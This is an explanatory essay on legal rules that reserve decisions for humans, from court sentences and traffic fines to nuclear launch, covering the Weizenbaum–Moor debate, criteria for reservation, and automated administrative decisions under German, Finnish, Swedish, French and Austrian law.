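# Decisions reserved for humans in law and policy

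## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

Some laws and policies reserve certain decisions for humans, which means that the decision is valid or permitted only if a human makes it. These reservations include killing in war, launching nuclear weapons, ruling in court, sending people to prison, using administrative discretion, passing laws and voting. Many are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and their drafters were worried about other people, such as a minister who might jail opponents without trial. They matter in a new way now that software can produce the ruling, the risk score or the list of targets that officials once had to work out themselves.

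A Latvian speeding fine and a Dutch prison sentence show the difference a reservation makes. In Latvia, a speed camera photographs a car, and a computer system reads the number plate, finds the owner and prepares a fine. According to Danovskis (2025), in *The Use of Automated Decision-Making Systems by the Government in Latvia*, the fine is valid without an official's signature, and its amount follows from how far the car exceeded the limit, so no one has to exercise judgment. In the Netherlands, only the judiciary may impose a sentence that takes away a person's liberty, under Article 113 of the constitution (Legislationline's English text, *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 2008). Even if a computer worked through the same file as the court and arrived at the same number of months, its answer would have no legal force until a court adopted it.

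Both examples need a qualification. Latvian staff do check the camera fines by hand, because the system misreads plates in fog and rain and, as Danovskis explains, catching an error early is cheaper than handling an appeal. But the fine does not depend on a signature. The stakes are also low. The Latvian parliament's *Law on Administrative Liability*, which covers minor offences, caps an individual's fine at €2,000 in most cases and does not provide for prison. The Dutch clause does not mention machines, so reading "the judiciary" as human judges is an inference. It is a safe one, since under the same constitution judges are appointed for life and retire at an age that parliament sets.

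### Who decides, what counts as deciding, and what comes before

A rule that reserves a decision for humans has three parts: who must decide, which act counts as the decision, and what a machine may do beforehand. Drafters usually define the first carefully and leave the other two vague.

Even the first can be hard to find. Latvia's general statute on administrative decisions gives the power to decide to "an institution", which can be a legal entity, a unit of one, or an official. That wording does not require a person. The requirement comes from a separate statute on the legal force of documents, under which a written decision needs a signature unless another law makes an exception. In Flanders, by contrast, a judge annulled a speeding fine because only a police officer may establish that someone was speeding, as newmobility.news' *Annulment of traffic fine puts average speed control system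 under pressure* (2025) reports. The fine came from an average-speed check run by a private company, TaaS, whose system had established the offence automatically.

Dutch traffic fines best illustrate the second part, which act counts as the decision. The authorities issued nearly eight million of these fines in 2024. Equipment detects the conduct in about 75% of cases, according to *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the Dutch traffic-fines act. Enforcement officers then look at every photograph from the fixed cameras, decide whether it shows an offence, and impose the fine. (Police officers do this work for mobile radar, according to CJIB's *Besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), the collection agency's reply to a freedom-of-information request.) A computer fills in the amount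 from a fixed tariff, so the officer decides whether there will be a fine but not how large it is.

In 2016 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on how little an official has to consider before imposing a fine. The vehicle authority had compared its registers by computer and found a vehicle without a valid roadworthiness inspection, and the owner was fined €130. Under the statute, a competent official imposes such fines. An appeal court reasoned that because imposing the fine is a power and not a duty, there must be some opportunity to ask whether special circumstances make it wrong, and a fully automatic process offered none. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding nothing in the statute's text or purpose that limits the power to cases where somebody has first looked for special circumstances. Verbaan (2016), in *Geautomatiseerd handhaven, zonder automatische verificatie van bijzondere omstandigheden*,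 thought the ruling understandable given the legislative history, but pointed out that the wording still calls for an official and at least suggests a preference for individual assessment. On the court's reading, a law can reserve a decision for a human and leave that person with almost nothing to decide. De Wilde and Nauta report that in current practice an official does judge whether each of these register-based fines should go out.

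Most reservations leave open what a machine may do before the human decides. Danovskis finds no Latvian rule against letting a system prepare a decision in full, provided that an official checks and signs it, and he accepts that this can blur the line between a signed decision and an automated one. But preparation shapes the choice. Davidovic (2025), in *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, follows a pilot or drone operator through observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software may first classify the people on the ground as armed or unarmed, then estimate the chance that a strike would kill one of them, then propose courses of action and recommend one. At each step the software narrows the options, so the pilot still chooses, but only among those that remain, and often can't tell why the software excluded the others.

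A few rules do cover the steps leading up to a decision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a 2024 White House framework that barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the warning and analysis that come before the order. A bill that the Latvian government sent to parliament would instead have restricted the type of machine, keeping machine learning out of minor-offence cases altogether but still allowing simpler automatic fines.

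### Review, supervision and disclosure

Laws on automated decisions often require human involvement in other ways. These requirements are easy to confuse with reserving a decision for humans, but they offer less protection.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contains both something close to a reservation and a right to ask for a human afterwards. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), a law firm's overview of the case law, stresses that this right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it is not a blanket ban. A contract, a statute or the person's explicit consent can also lift the restriction. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest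 the outcome.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, illustrate the difference with an online loan application. In one version, a human decides whether to grant the loan after reading a machine-generated profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the answer goes straight to the applicant. Even if applicants have a right to review, the algorithm's refusal stands until they use it. They also need to know what to object to. Mike (2026) argues that explanations of how the system reached its result are legally necessary for people to contest it, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and other institutional safeguards.

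Dutch traffic fines give a rough idea of how many people would object to a decision. De Wilde and Nauta found that just over 6% of the fines in 2023 led to an administrative appeal, that a third of those appeals got the fine annulled, and that fewer than 1% of fines went on to a court. Officers had already examined these fines, and the sums were small, so the figures do not carry over directly to loans or welfare benefits. Still, they suggest that where people are involved only through review, no human will ever look at most decisions.

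A duty to supervise is different again, because the supervisor is responsible for the system and need not make the individual decisions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, including by stepping in or stopping them. In practice, the duty can also involve very little. Irena Barkane, a Latvian legal scholar whom Danovskis quotes, warns that an agency could carry out human oversight of facial recognition as "a simple validation of all system results, making it fully automated".

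Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. Latvian municipalities generate most property-tax notices without human involvement, and each notice must state that it was prepared electronically and is valid without a signature. If the amount is wrong, it is up to the taxpayer to contest it.

### The legal forms, from strongest to weakest

Reservations also differ in how hard they are to remove and in what happens when somebody ignores them. Roughly in order of strength, they take these forms:

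- A constitutional clause, such as the Dutch rule on prison sentences, which parliament cannot lift by ordinary statute.
- A statutory ban. Latvian authorities that handle crimes and minor offences may not take decisions with adverse legal effects by automated processing alone, unless a law or regulation with safeguards allows it.
- A condition of validity, such as the Latvian signature rule. No one need be punished for breaking it, because a document without the signature has no legal force.
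- A policy directive. The 2024 White House framework on nuclear weapons was an instruction to executive agencies, and a president can withdraw such an instruction without asking Congress.
- A political promise. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a statement that no court can enforce.
- A contract term. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as credit and employment, without human review.

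Parts of this ranking are debatable. A condition of validity may help the person affected more than a ban would, because breaching it makes the decision invalid. The Flemish driver had only to show that the wrong party had established the offence. A contract term, unlike a promise between presidents, can be enforced in court, but it ranks last because it binds only the parties, ends when they agree to end it, and usually gives nothing to the loan applicant or employee whose case the machine decided.

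A rule with a stronger legal form does not necessarily protect more of the decision. The White House directive was weak in form but covered the steps before and after the president's choice. The Latvian signature rule is law, but a signature is enough to satisfy it.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate mostly skips these distinctions and focuses on whether there is a "human in the loop", a phrase from control engineering. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, starts from a 1965 review of AI for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Military writers later added a third category. In the definitions that Human Rights Watch published in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override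 it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction.

DiNapoli's main objection to these three levels of control is that a person's level depends on where one draws the loop. The example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping the distance, which the driver merely watches. Weapons raise the same problem. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that take direction from a human pilot nearby, an arrangement that Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared to calling plays in football. One might put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a person who gives only the initial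 order as out of it.

DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a target is "in the loop" whether they spend an hour with the evidence or click "approve" within a second. And the phrase directs attention to the moment of approval, though much of the human influence on an automated system comes earlier, from the people who design it and set its limits.

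The Dutch speeding fine shows why phrases such as "in the loop" cannot settle who decides. The officer who checks the photograph is in the loop on whether there will be a fine, but not on its amount. To describe that arrangement, one has to say who acts, which act has legal effect and what the computer has already fixed, and the phrase adds nothing to that description. This matters for drafting because the phrase appears in official rules. The White House framework referred to a human "in the loop", but the list of actions after those words determined what the rule covered.

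### The protected decisions

The table gives the usual rule for each of the main reserved decisions. Wording and force vary from country to country.

| Decision | Typical rule | Binding or not |
|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (United States) | As military policy |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Humans inform, take and carry out the decision (United States) | As policy |
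| Ruling in court | A judge gives the ruling | Yes, mostly through constitutions and procedural law |
| Sentencing to prison | Only a court may impose the sentence | Yes |
| Using administrative discretion | An official decides where the law leaves a choice | Yes, in countries with such a rule |
| Making law | Elected members vote on the bill | Yes |
| Voting and holding office | Only natural persons who meet conditions such as age and citizenship | Yes |

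Some of the best-known statements about AI have less legal force than they appear to. Recital 61 of the AI Act, on keeping final judicial decisions with humans, is in the preamble and is not binding by itself. Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025, on human action in nuclear launch, is a statement of policy. The firmest rules in the table protect courts and elections, and most of them predate AI. Human control over the decisions that could kill the most people depends largely on policies that a government can rewrite.

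A rule that reserves a decision for a human can fail without any change to its text, if the official signs whatever the system proposes. It can also fail when a legislature or president removes it after concluding that the machine does the job better. For each decision in the table, we should therefore ask whether a person still makes it and whether the rule will last.

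## How the reserved decisions are chosen

Many of these rules are older than AI, so their texts rarely explain why a human has to make the decision. The debate about why some decisions should be reserved for humans began separately, in the 1970s, between a computer scientist and a philosopher. The computer scientist wanted to permanently bar computers from some tasks, while the philosopher wanted to see how well computers did them before deciding.

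### Weizenbaum against Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. As *The Limits of Computation* recounts, he framed his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, partly around that program, and argued that there should be limits to what people ask computers to do. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes the central passage, which is about judges and psychiatrists. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

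1. Whatever intelligence a computer acquires will be alien to genuine human concerns.
2. Its decisions therefore rest on grounds that no human being should accept, even when the decisions are correct.
3. Courts owe defendants, and psychiatrists owe patients, decisions on grounds that people can accept. (Weizenbaum implies this step without stating it.)
4. So people ought not to give computers such tasks, however well the computers perform them.

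No accuracy figure could refute this argument, since Weizenbaum grants that the computer may get the answer right. The argument depends on step 2, which, according to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he supports by distinguishing deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing comes from judgment, which can take in emotions and other things that resist calculation.

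Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, started from the premise that computers do make decisions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula that it adjusted as it played, and eventually beat a champion. Moor treated how well computers decide as an empirical question. He said we can check their record when the standard of success is clear, as in betting on horses, and the reasons they offer when it is fuzzy, as in a professor's grading. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, could explain its recommendations, and in an early evaluation experts found 75% of its therapies acceptable.

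Moor used this to answer step 2. The "grounds" of a decision could mean the machine's internal workings or the justification it gives, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Being an outsider also doesn't make a decider incompetent, since a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches them.

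Moor also rejected three simple rules for limiting computers. The first would keep them from making any decision that humans want to make, but if a machine's diagnoses saved many lives, our wish to do the job ourselves would be a poor reason to refuse them. The second would bar computers wherever humans are more competent, but slightly worse decisions may be acceptable if using a computer spares people dull or dangerous work. The third would require that humans always be able to override the machine. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that cause far fewer deaths except when people intervene, and concluded that it could then be right to remove the override.

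He himself thought we should let computers decide wherever that serves our goals and values better. This depends largely on how competent the computers are, but also on the other consequences of handing the decision over. His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because we would have no further standard to check the answer against. He thought this would rule out very little, since people seldom change their basic values.

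Moor has the stronger argument about competence, but a defendant may want more from a judge than a good justification. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* gives Weizenbaum's second step a firmer basis. On its account, a machine that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of the reasons against causing it, so its decisions differ in kind from a person's, though they need not be morally worse. If a judge treats me unjustly, I can say that somebody has wronged me, which is hard to say of a program. Moor partly conceded the point, noting that nobody can sue a computer. He thought people had a continuing duty to ask how good the machine is and why it should decide, though he expected economic pressure to stop them asking.

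The exception for basic values is harder to defend. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that we can keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. A program that sets prison terms, for example, has to weigh public safety against the offender's prospects of reform, and statutes seldom specify how much weight each should get. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers about a related principle, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The psychologist Joshua Greene liked its spirit but wondered how anyone could delegate something to a flexible, open-ended machine without delegating everything. An employer who asks an assistant to solve a problem does not list the unacceptable solutions, such as killing someone.

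So Moor's exception is either much wider than he thought or much weaker. If ranking one value above another in a single case counts as deciding basic values, the exception covers much of what judges and ministers do. If only replacing our values wholesale counts, the exception does not rule out the prison-term program.

### Six criteria

People who argue today for reserving decisions for humans usually give more specific reasons than either man did. Six reasons are common. Each applies to some decisions that hardly anyone wants to reserve and leaves out others that almost everyone wants to reserve.

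A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it. This criterion covers killing and nuclear launch, but it also covers firing an airbag, which drivers don't want to approve themselves. Weizenbaum's own version was broader. According to Downes, who thinks this part of the argument is weak, Weizenbaum wanted to reject technology with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. The criterion leaves out legislation, because a parliament can repeal a law.

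Choosing decisions by severity, the size of the harm if the decision goes wrong, would reserve too many for humans, for the reason Moor gave. Higher stakes in medicine or on the road strengthen the case for letting whoever decides best make the decision, human or not. Severity also fails to explain why no country lets software cast a vote, since a single ballot almost never changes a result.

Some decisions call for an open value judgment, which no fact or agreed measure can settle. The law of war, for example, forbids attacks that would do "excessive" harm to civilians in relation to the expected military advantage. Schuller (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, observes that most commanders would refuse to bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on the roof, but people argue endlessly about less extreme cases. A programmer can encode "do not kill more than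 five civilians" but can only approximate "do the right thing". Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, holds that humans may never hand over the decision to kill, but he thinks it too simple to keep AI out of every situation that resists measurement, since that could cancel its military advantage. If open value judgment were the general test, marking essays would also be reserved for humans, but finding that a defendant was at the scene would not, because that is a question of fact.

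One reason to reserve a decision for humans is the need for someone answerable, meaning a person who can explain the decision and take the blame for it. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible. But almost every harmful decision needs someone answerable, and the law can often provide that without reserving the decision for a human, by making an agency or a company liable for what its system does. Voters, on the other hand, answer to nobody for their votes, and the secret ballot exists partly to ensure this.

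The criterion that authority comes from persons concerns who is entitled to decide. Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the constitution. This is the natural reason for reserving lawmaking and court rulings. The criterion is less useful for private decisions, such as whom a company dismisses, and it covers too much of government, because a property-tax notice is also an exercise of public authority. It is also partly circular, because Latvia's parliament gave legal force to fines that no official signs, and the criterion does not explain why a parliament shouldn't do the same for court rulings.

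The sixth criterion is restraint on state power. A government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse or disclose what they were told to do. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) recall that a career official's disclosure drew attention to President Donald Trump's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to impeachment proceedings. They fear that AI in surveillance and lethal operations will leave nobody in a position to object. Applied strictly, the argument would keep clerks in every government office. It also depends on officials being the restraining influence, but where police stop drivers because of their race, using cameras instead may restrain the state more.

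The table applies the criteria to the main reserved decisions. The ratings are rough, and several are open to argument.

| Decision | Irreversible | Severe | Open value judgment | Someone answerable | Authority from persons | Restraint on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: few may survive to ask | Yes | Partly: one leader may give the order |
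| Judging | Partly: appeals exist | Varies | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentencing | Partly: nobody can return time served | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislating | No | Varies | Yes | Yes, at elections | Yes | Partly |
| Voting | No | No, for one ballot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The only criteria that come close to covering all six decisions are that a decision requires an open value judgment and that its authority must come from people. Both also cover many decisions that officials already delegate. The case for reserving killing and nuclear launch rests mainly on harm that nobody can undo, while the case for reserving legislation and voting rests on who is entitled to decide. Both arguments apply to courts. As machines make fewer mistakes, the argument from harm weakens but the argument from entitlement does not.

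### An older test, written for contractors

For decades, the US government has distinguished between decisions its own employees must make and those it can contract out to companies. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines a function as "inherently governmental" if it is so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), better known as Policy Letter 11-01, sets out two tests for applying this definition, and contractors may not perform a function that meets either one.

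The first test is whether a function is by nature an exercise of sovereign power. Arresting people, sentencing them to prison and representing the country in an international body all qualify, however little discretion they involve. The second test is whether a function involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others were available. A function does not qualify under this test if existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials supervise the results. Gathering information and giving advice normally fall outside the definition.

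An adviser can still end up making a reserved decision in practice, so the letter includes a category of work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, such as drafting policy documents, preparing technical evaluations of bids and giving officials legal advice. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, the Congressional Research Service's report on the policy, notes that the letter lists such work without defining it. Contractors may do the work, but an agency must give special consideration to using its own staff and must watch any contractor closely. The concern is that a contractor's draft may come so close to the final product that the official has nothing left to decide. A review does not count if it is a "rubber stamp", which the letter describes as one where the official depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot assess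 the draft or consider alternatives. Few other reservations include such a category, so it may be the most useful one to adopt in rules for AI.

The procurement rules still ban contracting out these functions. The FAR Council announced a rewritten text in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025), and Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a marked-up comparison with the old version, shows that the rewrite kept the ban and its list of 20 functions.

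It is less clear how far the ban applies to AI. It forbids agencies to use contracts to perform these functions, so an agency that built its own system would not obviously violate it. Goodwin and Salem nevertheless regard AI as a second wave of outsourcing. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and the second replaces both with privately developed systems. *Inherently Human Functions*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, proposes a parallel category of decisions that humans must make, though it notes that the older category has "often vexed and frustrated agencies". Some officials have applied the older category's language to AI. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a US tender notice in which the government promises not to delegate decision-making authority on inherently governmental functions to any AI tool.

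The analogy has limits. An official can ask human evaluators to explain or reconsider a rating. But Tillipman points out in *Abdicated Judgment* that when a commercial AI system has rated the bids, the agency may lack both the technical skill and the contractual right to find out how the system weighed them.

### Missiles, fines, organs and pardons

A ship's gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon, as reported by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Such guns have been in service for decades with little protest. Their usual target has nobody aboard, and a sailor might react too late. Severity favours using the machine here, because a missile that gets through may kill the crew. Firing over empty sea involves little value judgment, but it involves more if the gun might mistake an airliner for a missile. The commander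 accepts that risk in advance by switching the system on, so a sensible rule would reserve that decision for a human and leave each shot to the gun.

With camera fines, the criteria conflict. A fine is an act of state power against an individual, so authority, answerability and restraint all favour an official. But the sum is small, the state can refund it, and a fixed tariff leaves nothing to weigh. The fixed tariff would be essential under German law, which allows fully automated administrative decisions only where officials have no discretion. The American list makes a related exception for contractors, who may collect fines from visitors to places such as national parks if the amount is predetermined, though collecting a fine is a lesser power than imposing one. Latvia accepts a speeding fine with no official behind it, while the Flemish judge insisted on a police officer. The two positions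 give different weight to authority, and neither rests on a factual mistake.

Many transplant systems rank patients by formula, and a doctor then accepts or declines the organ on the patient's behalf. They do this even though organ allocation seems a stronger candidate for a human decider than most court work. A wrong choice can kill, nobody can reverse it, and no fact settles whether the sickest patient should come before the one who would live longest. Still, few people would prefer to let a surgeon choose freely among patients. Humans make the value judgment when they set the weights for urgency, waiting time and expected benefit. This is close to what Moor had in mind, and it shows that an open value judgment does not always require a human decision in each case. It works only where people can agree on the weights beforehand, and they have not agreed on how to weigh "excessive" civilian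 harm.

Pardons also fit the six criteria poorly, but for a different reason. Severity explains little about why a person should decide, because a pardon spares someone harm, and neither does answerability, because the US president can grant one without giving reasons. Authority explains more, because the Constitution names the president. But people also seem to want one decision that no rule governs, and none of the six criteria quite captures that wish. A pardon sets aside a result that the general rules produced. If software granted pardons by formula, the formula would be one more general rule, and the legislature might as well write it into the sentencing code.

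### Principle or alarm

Officials rarely draw up lists of reserved decisions by working through criteria like these. They usually start with examples and use the tests mostly to extend them. For Policy Letter 11-01, the procurement office kept a long-standing list of examples and then invited comments. More than 30,000 people replied, most of them with the same form letter asking the government to reserve more work. The office refused to reserve everything closely associated with inherently governmental functions, but after the comments and further internal discussion it added combat and some security work to the list. It also conceded that its test based on the nature of a function might have limited value.

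The newer lists concern AI directly, and their items are usually called "red lines". The best known is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on September 22, 2025. Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with robust enforcement.

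The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not itself specify the limits. Its website gives examples, including bans on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and on killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, but states that the campaign endorses no specific line. Segerie, one of the lead organisers, defended this in an online exchange with a critic, arguing that the exact wording is delicate and has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. This is reasonable diplomacy, but it means that signing the Call does not show that a signatory supports any particular reservation.

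The campaign's launch statement appeals openly to alarm, citing engineered pandemics and recent suicides linked to AI. Its website adds a political argument, that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. The website also reports that the same six areas of risk, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the safety of children, came up independently at each of the campaign's workshops. This is weak evidence of a shared principle, since people who attend workshops on AI red lines are likely to have similar worries. Nuclear launch, though prominent among the examples, is not one of the six areas, and the nearest is help with building nuclear and other such weapons.

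The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, comes closer to a principle. It proposes that a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. The group admits that some of its own examples fail. For instance, it is hard to define what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction, and countries disagree about discrimination. The second requirement relies on a strong, widely shared reaction instead of a reason. So did Weizenbaum, who by Downes's account wanted to reject any technology whose mere contemplation ought to disgust "every civilized person".

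The Rome Declaration of July 2026 uses similar wording. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). Almost anyone could support this wording, which leaves governments to decide which uses are reckless.

Companies have also restricted how their AI is used. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Goodwin and Salem agree that both uses need limits, but object that the limits depended on a vendor's resolve. They want Congress to set them by law.

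Most of these lists are about severe and irreversible harm, and alarm is a reasonable guide to that but a poor one to questions of authority. The Global Call's examples include nothing on judging, sentencing, legislating or voting. If a court gradually came to sign whatever rulings a machine drafted, it would cause no catastrophe on any particular day, so people who draw up a list in fear of catastrophe would probably overlook the change.

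## Discretion as the limit on automated administrative decisions

Most decisions a state makes about individuals are routine, such as tax assessments, benefit awards and vehicle registrations. Campaigners for red lines rarely mention these decisions, but several countries have laws on which ones a computer may make alone. Germany allows a computer to decide alone only where the law leaves the official no choice.

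### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on January 1, 2017, covers the "administrative act", the German term for an authority's binding decision in an individual case. According to the text in Lexmea's online edition of the Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue such a decision entirely by automatic equipment only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

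Discretion (*Ermessen*) is an authority's freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. If an office "may" under the law close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules, the office can close the restaurant, issue a warning or do nothing. A court will check only whether the office stayed within its powers and considered the relevant factors.

A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is an authority's freedom to judge whether the legal conditions for a decision are met. For example, the statute largely leaves it to the authority to decide whether a civil servant is "suitable" for promotion, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent. Most vague legal terms carry no such margin. A court can decide afresh whether a building "disfigures" a street, and in law that question has one right answer, even if people disagree about it.

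*Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling 2023) reports why parliament's finance committee supported excluding discretionary decisions from full automation. The committee reasoned that exercising discretion takes a human act of will, as does assessing the facts of an individual case. Full automation also requires authorisation in a statute, regulation or by-law. An internal guideline isn't enough, because agencies could then authorise themselves. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because someone has to reprogram the system whenever the law changes, and the legislature should choose where it is willing to accept the delay.

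The wording of section 35a covers traffic lights, because German lawyers treat a red light as an administrative act. Traffic lights had worked without officials for decades before 2017, so some scholars read an unwritten exception into the section, while others find the necessary permission in the road traffic regulations. The intended uses include online vehicle registration and notices for the fee that funds public broadcasting. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the ban on automating discretion for the broadcasting fee notices.

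Even where full automation is lawful, the authority must consider any facts a person reports that matter to the case and that the automated procedure would miss. The system then passes the case to an official.

Tax and social benefits have their own rules, which are looser than section 35a in that they need no further permission from the legislature. Offices may automate a decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. German tax returns have a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should consider, and filling it in takes the return out of fully automated processing. The rules are stricter than section 35a about when an official must handle a case. The finance committee explained that an official must handle a social-benefit case whenever a machine cannot match the facts to the legal conditions, even if the law leaves no discretion.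 Ludwigs and Velling think that a vague legal term can be reason enough to require an official under the tax and social rules, but not under the wording of section 35a.

### Finland, Sweden, France and Austria

Finland added general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. An authority may automate a decision if it has determined in advance that the matter does not require case-by-case consideration. The system must follow processing rules that people have written based on the law, so a machine-learning model cannot make the decision. If only part of a matter requires consideration, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the system.

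Sweden's law is more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automated decisions alongside decisions by one or more officials and makes no exception for discretionary ones. The limits on automation come from duties that apply to every Swedish authority, such as investigating the case properly, acting objectively and proportionately, and giving reasons.

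In France the Constitutional Council set the main limits in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. The government had proposed a data protection law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators objected that the administration would be giving up its power to assess individual situations. The Council upheld the law because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand, but it stressed several safeguards:

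- The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the case.
- On appeal, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The system may not process sensitive data, such as data about health.
- An algorithm that can revise its own rules, without the authority's control and validation, may not be the sole basis of a decision.

So French law can allow a computer to apply a discretionary power, provided that the authority has already settled how to use it.

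Austria has been moving in the same direction. Its current law requires a human official to approve every written decision. A 2026 draft would lift that requirement for types of cases a ministry designates by regulation. *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the draft, state that discretion does not in itself rule out full automation, because an agency can sometimes decide in advance how to exercise it. People could opt out at the start, or object afterwards to cancel the automated decision and get a human one. By late May the government had sent a bill to parliament, according to the impact assessment in Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026).

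### A benefit with a hardship clause

Suppose a town pays a rent supplement of €400 a month to households with a monthly income of up to €1,500, and €200 to those with up to €2,000. If it pays too much, it must reclaim the difference, but it "may waive repayment in whole or in part where repayment would cause hardship". Anna reports an income of €1,450 and receives €400 a month for half a year. Tax data then show that she was earning €1,600. She was entitled to only €200 a month, so she owes the town the difference, which is 6 × €200 = €1,200. She replies that she has since had an operation, lost her job and cannot pay.

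The table shows which steps a computer could take alone. The column for German social benefits is based on the assumption that the supplement falls under the social code, which has its own procedural rules.

| Step | Germany, section 35a | Germany, social benefits | Finland | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare income with the thresholds | Yes, if a legal provision permits it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
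| Calculate the €1,200 and demand it | Yes with permission, if the waiver is a separate decision | Yes, if nothing calls for an official | Yes, if the waiver is a separate decision | Yes | Yes |
| Judge whether repayment would cause hardship | Disputed | No, if it takes individual assessment | No | Yes, in principle | Only by criteria set in advance |
| Choose whether to waive, and how much | No | No | No | Yes, in principle | Only by criteria set in advance |

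Whether a computer can issue the demand for repayment depends on how the legislature drafted the waiver. If the town has to consider hardship before it demands the money, the demand involves discretion, and a computer cannot issue it under section 35a. If Anna has to apply for a waiver afterwards, the computer can send a demand to everyone who was overpaid, and an official will see only the people who apply. The Dutch Supreme Court considered a similar question about fines for vehicles without a valid inspection, and ruled that nobody had to look for special circumstances before a fine was issued.

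The German dispute about the third step arises because "hardship" is vague but normally leaves no margin of assessment, since a court can decide for itself whether Anna would suffer it. Section 35a, read literally, would therefore let a computer decide whether there is hardship. Some scholars still want to exclude such terms from automation, because they are just as hard to apply as terms that leave a margin. The dispute may matter little in practice, because Anna's letter contains facts that the automated procedure would miss, so an official has to read it.

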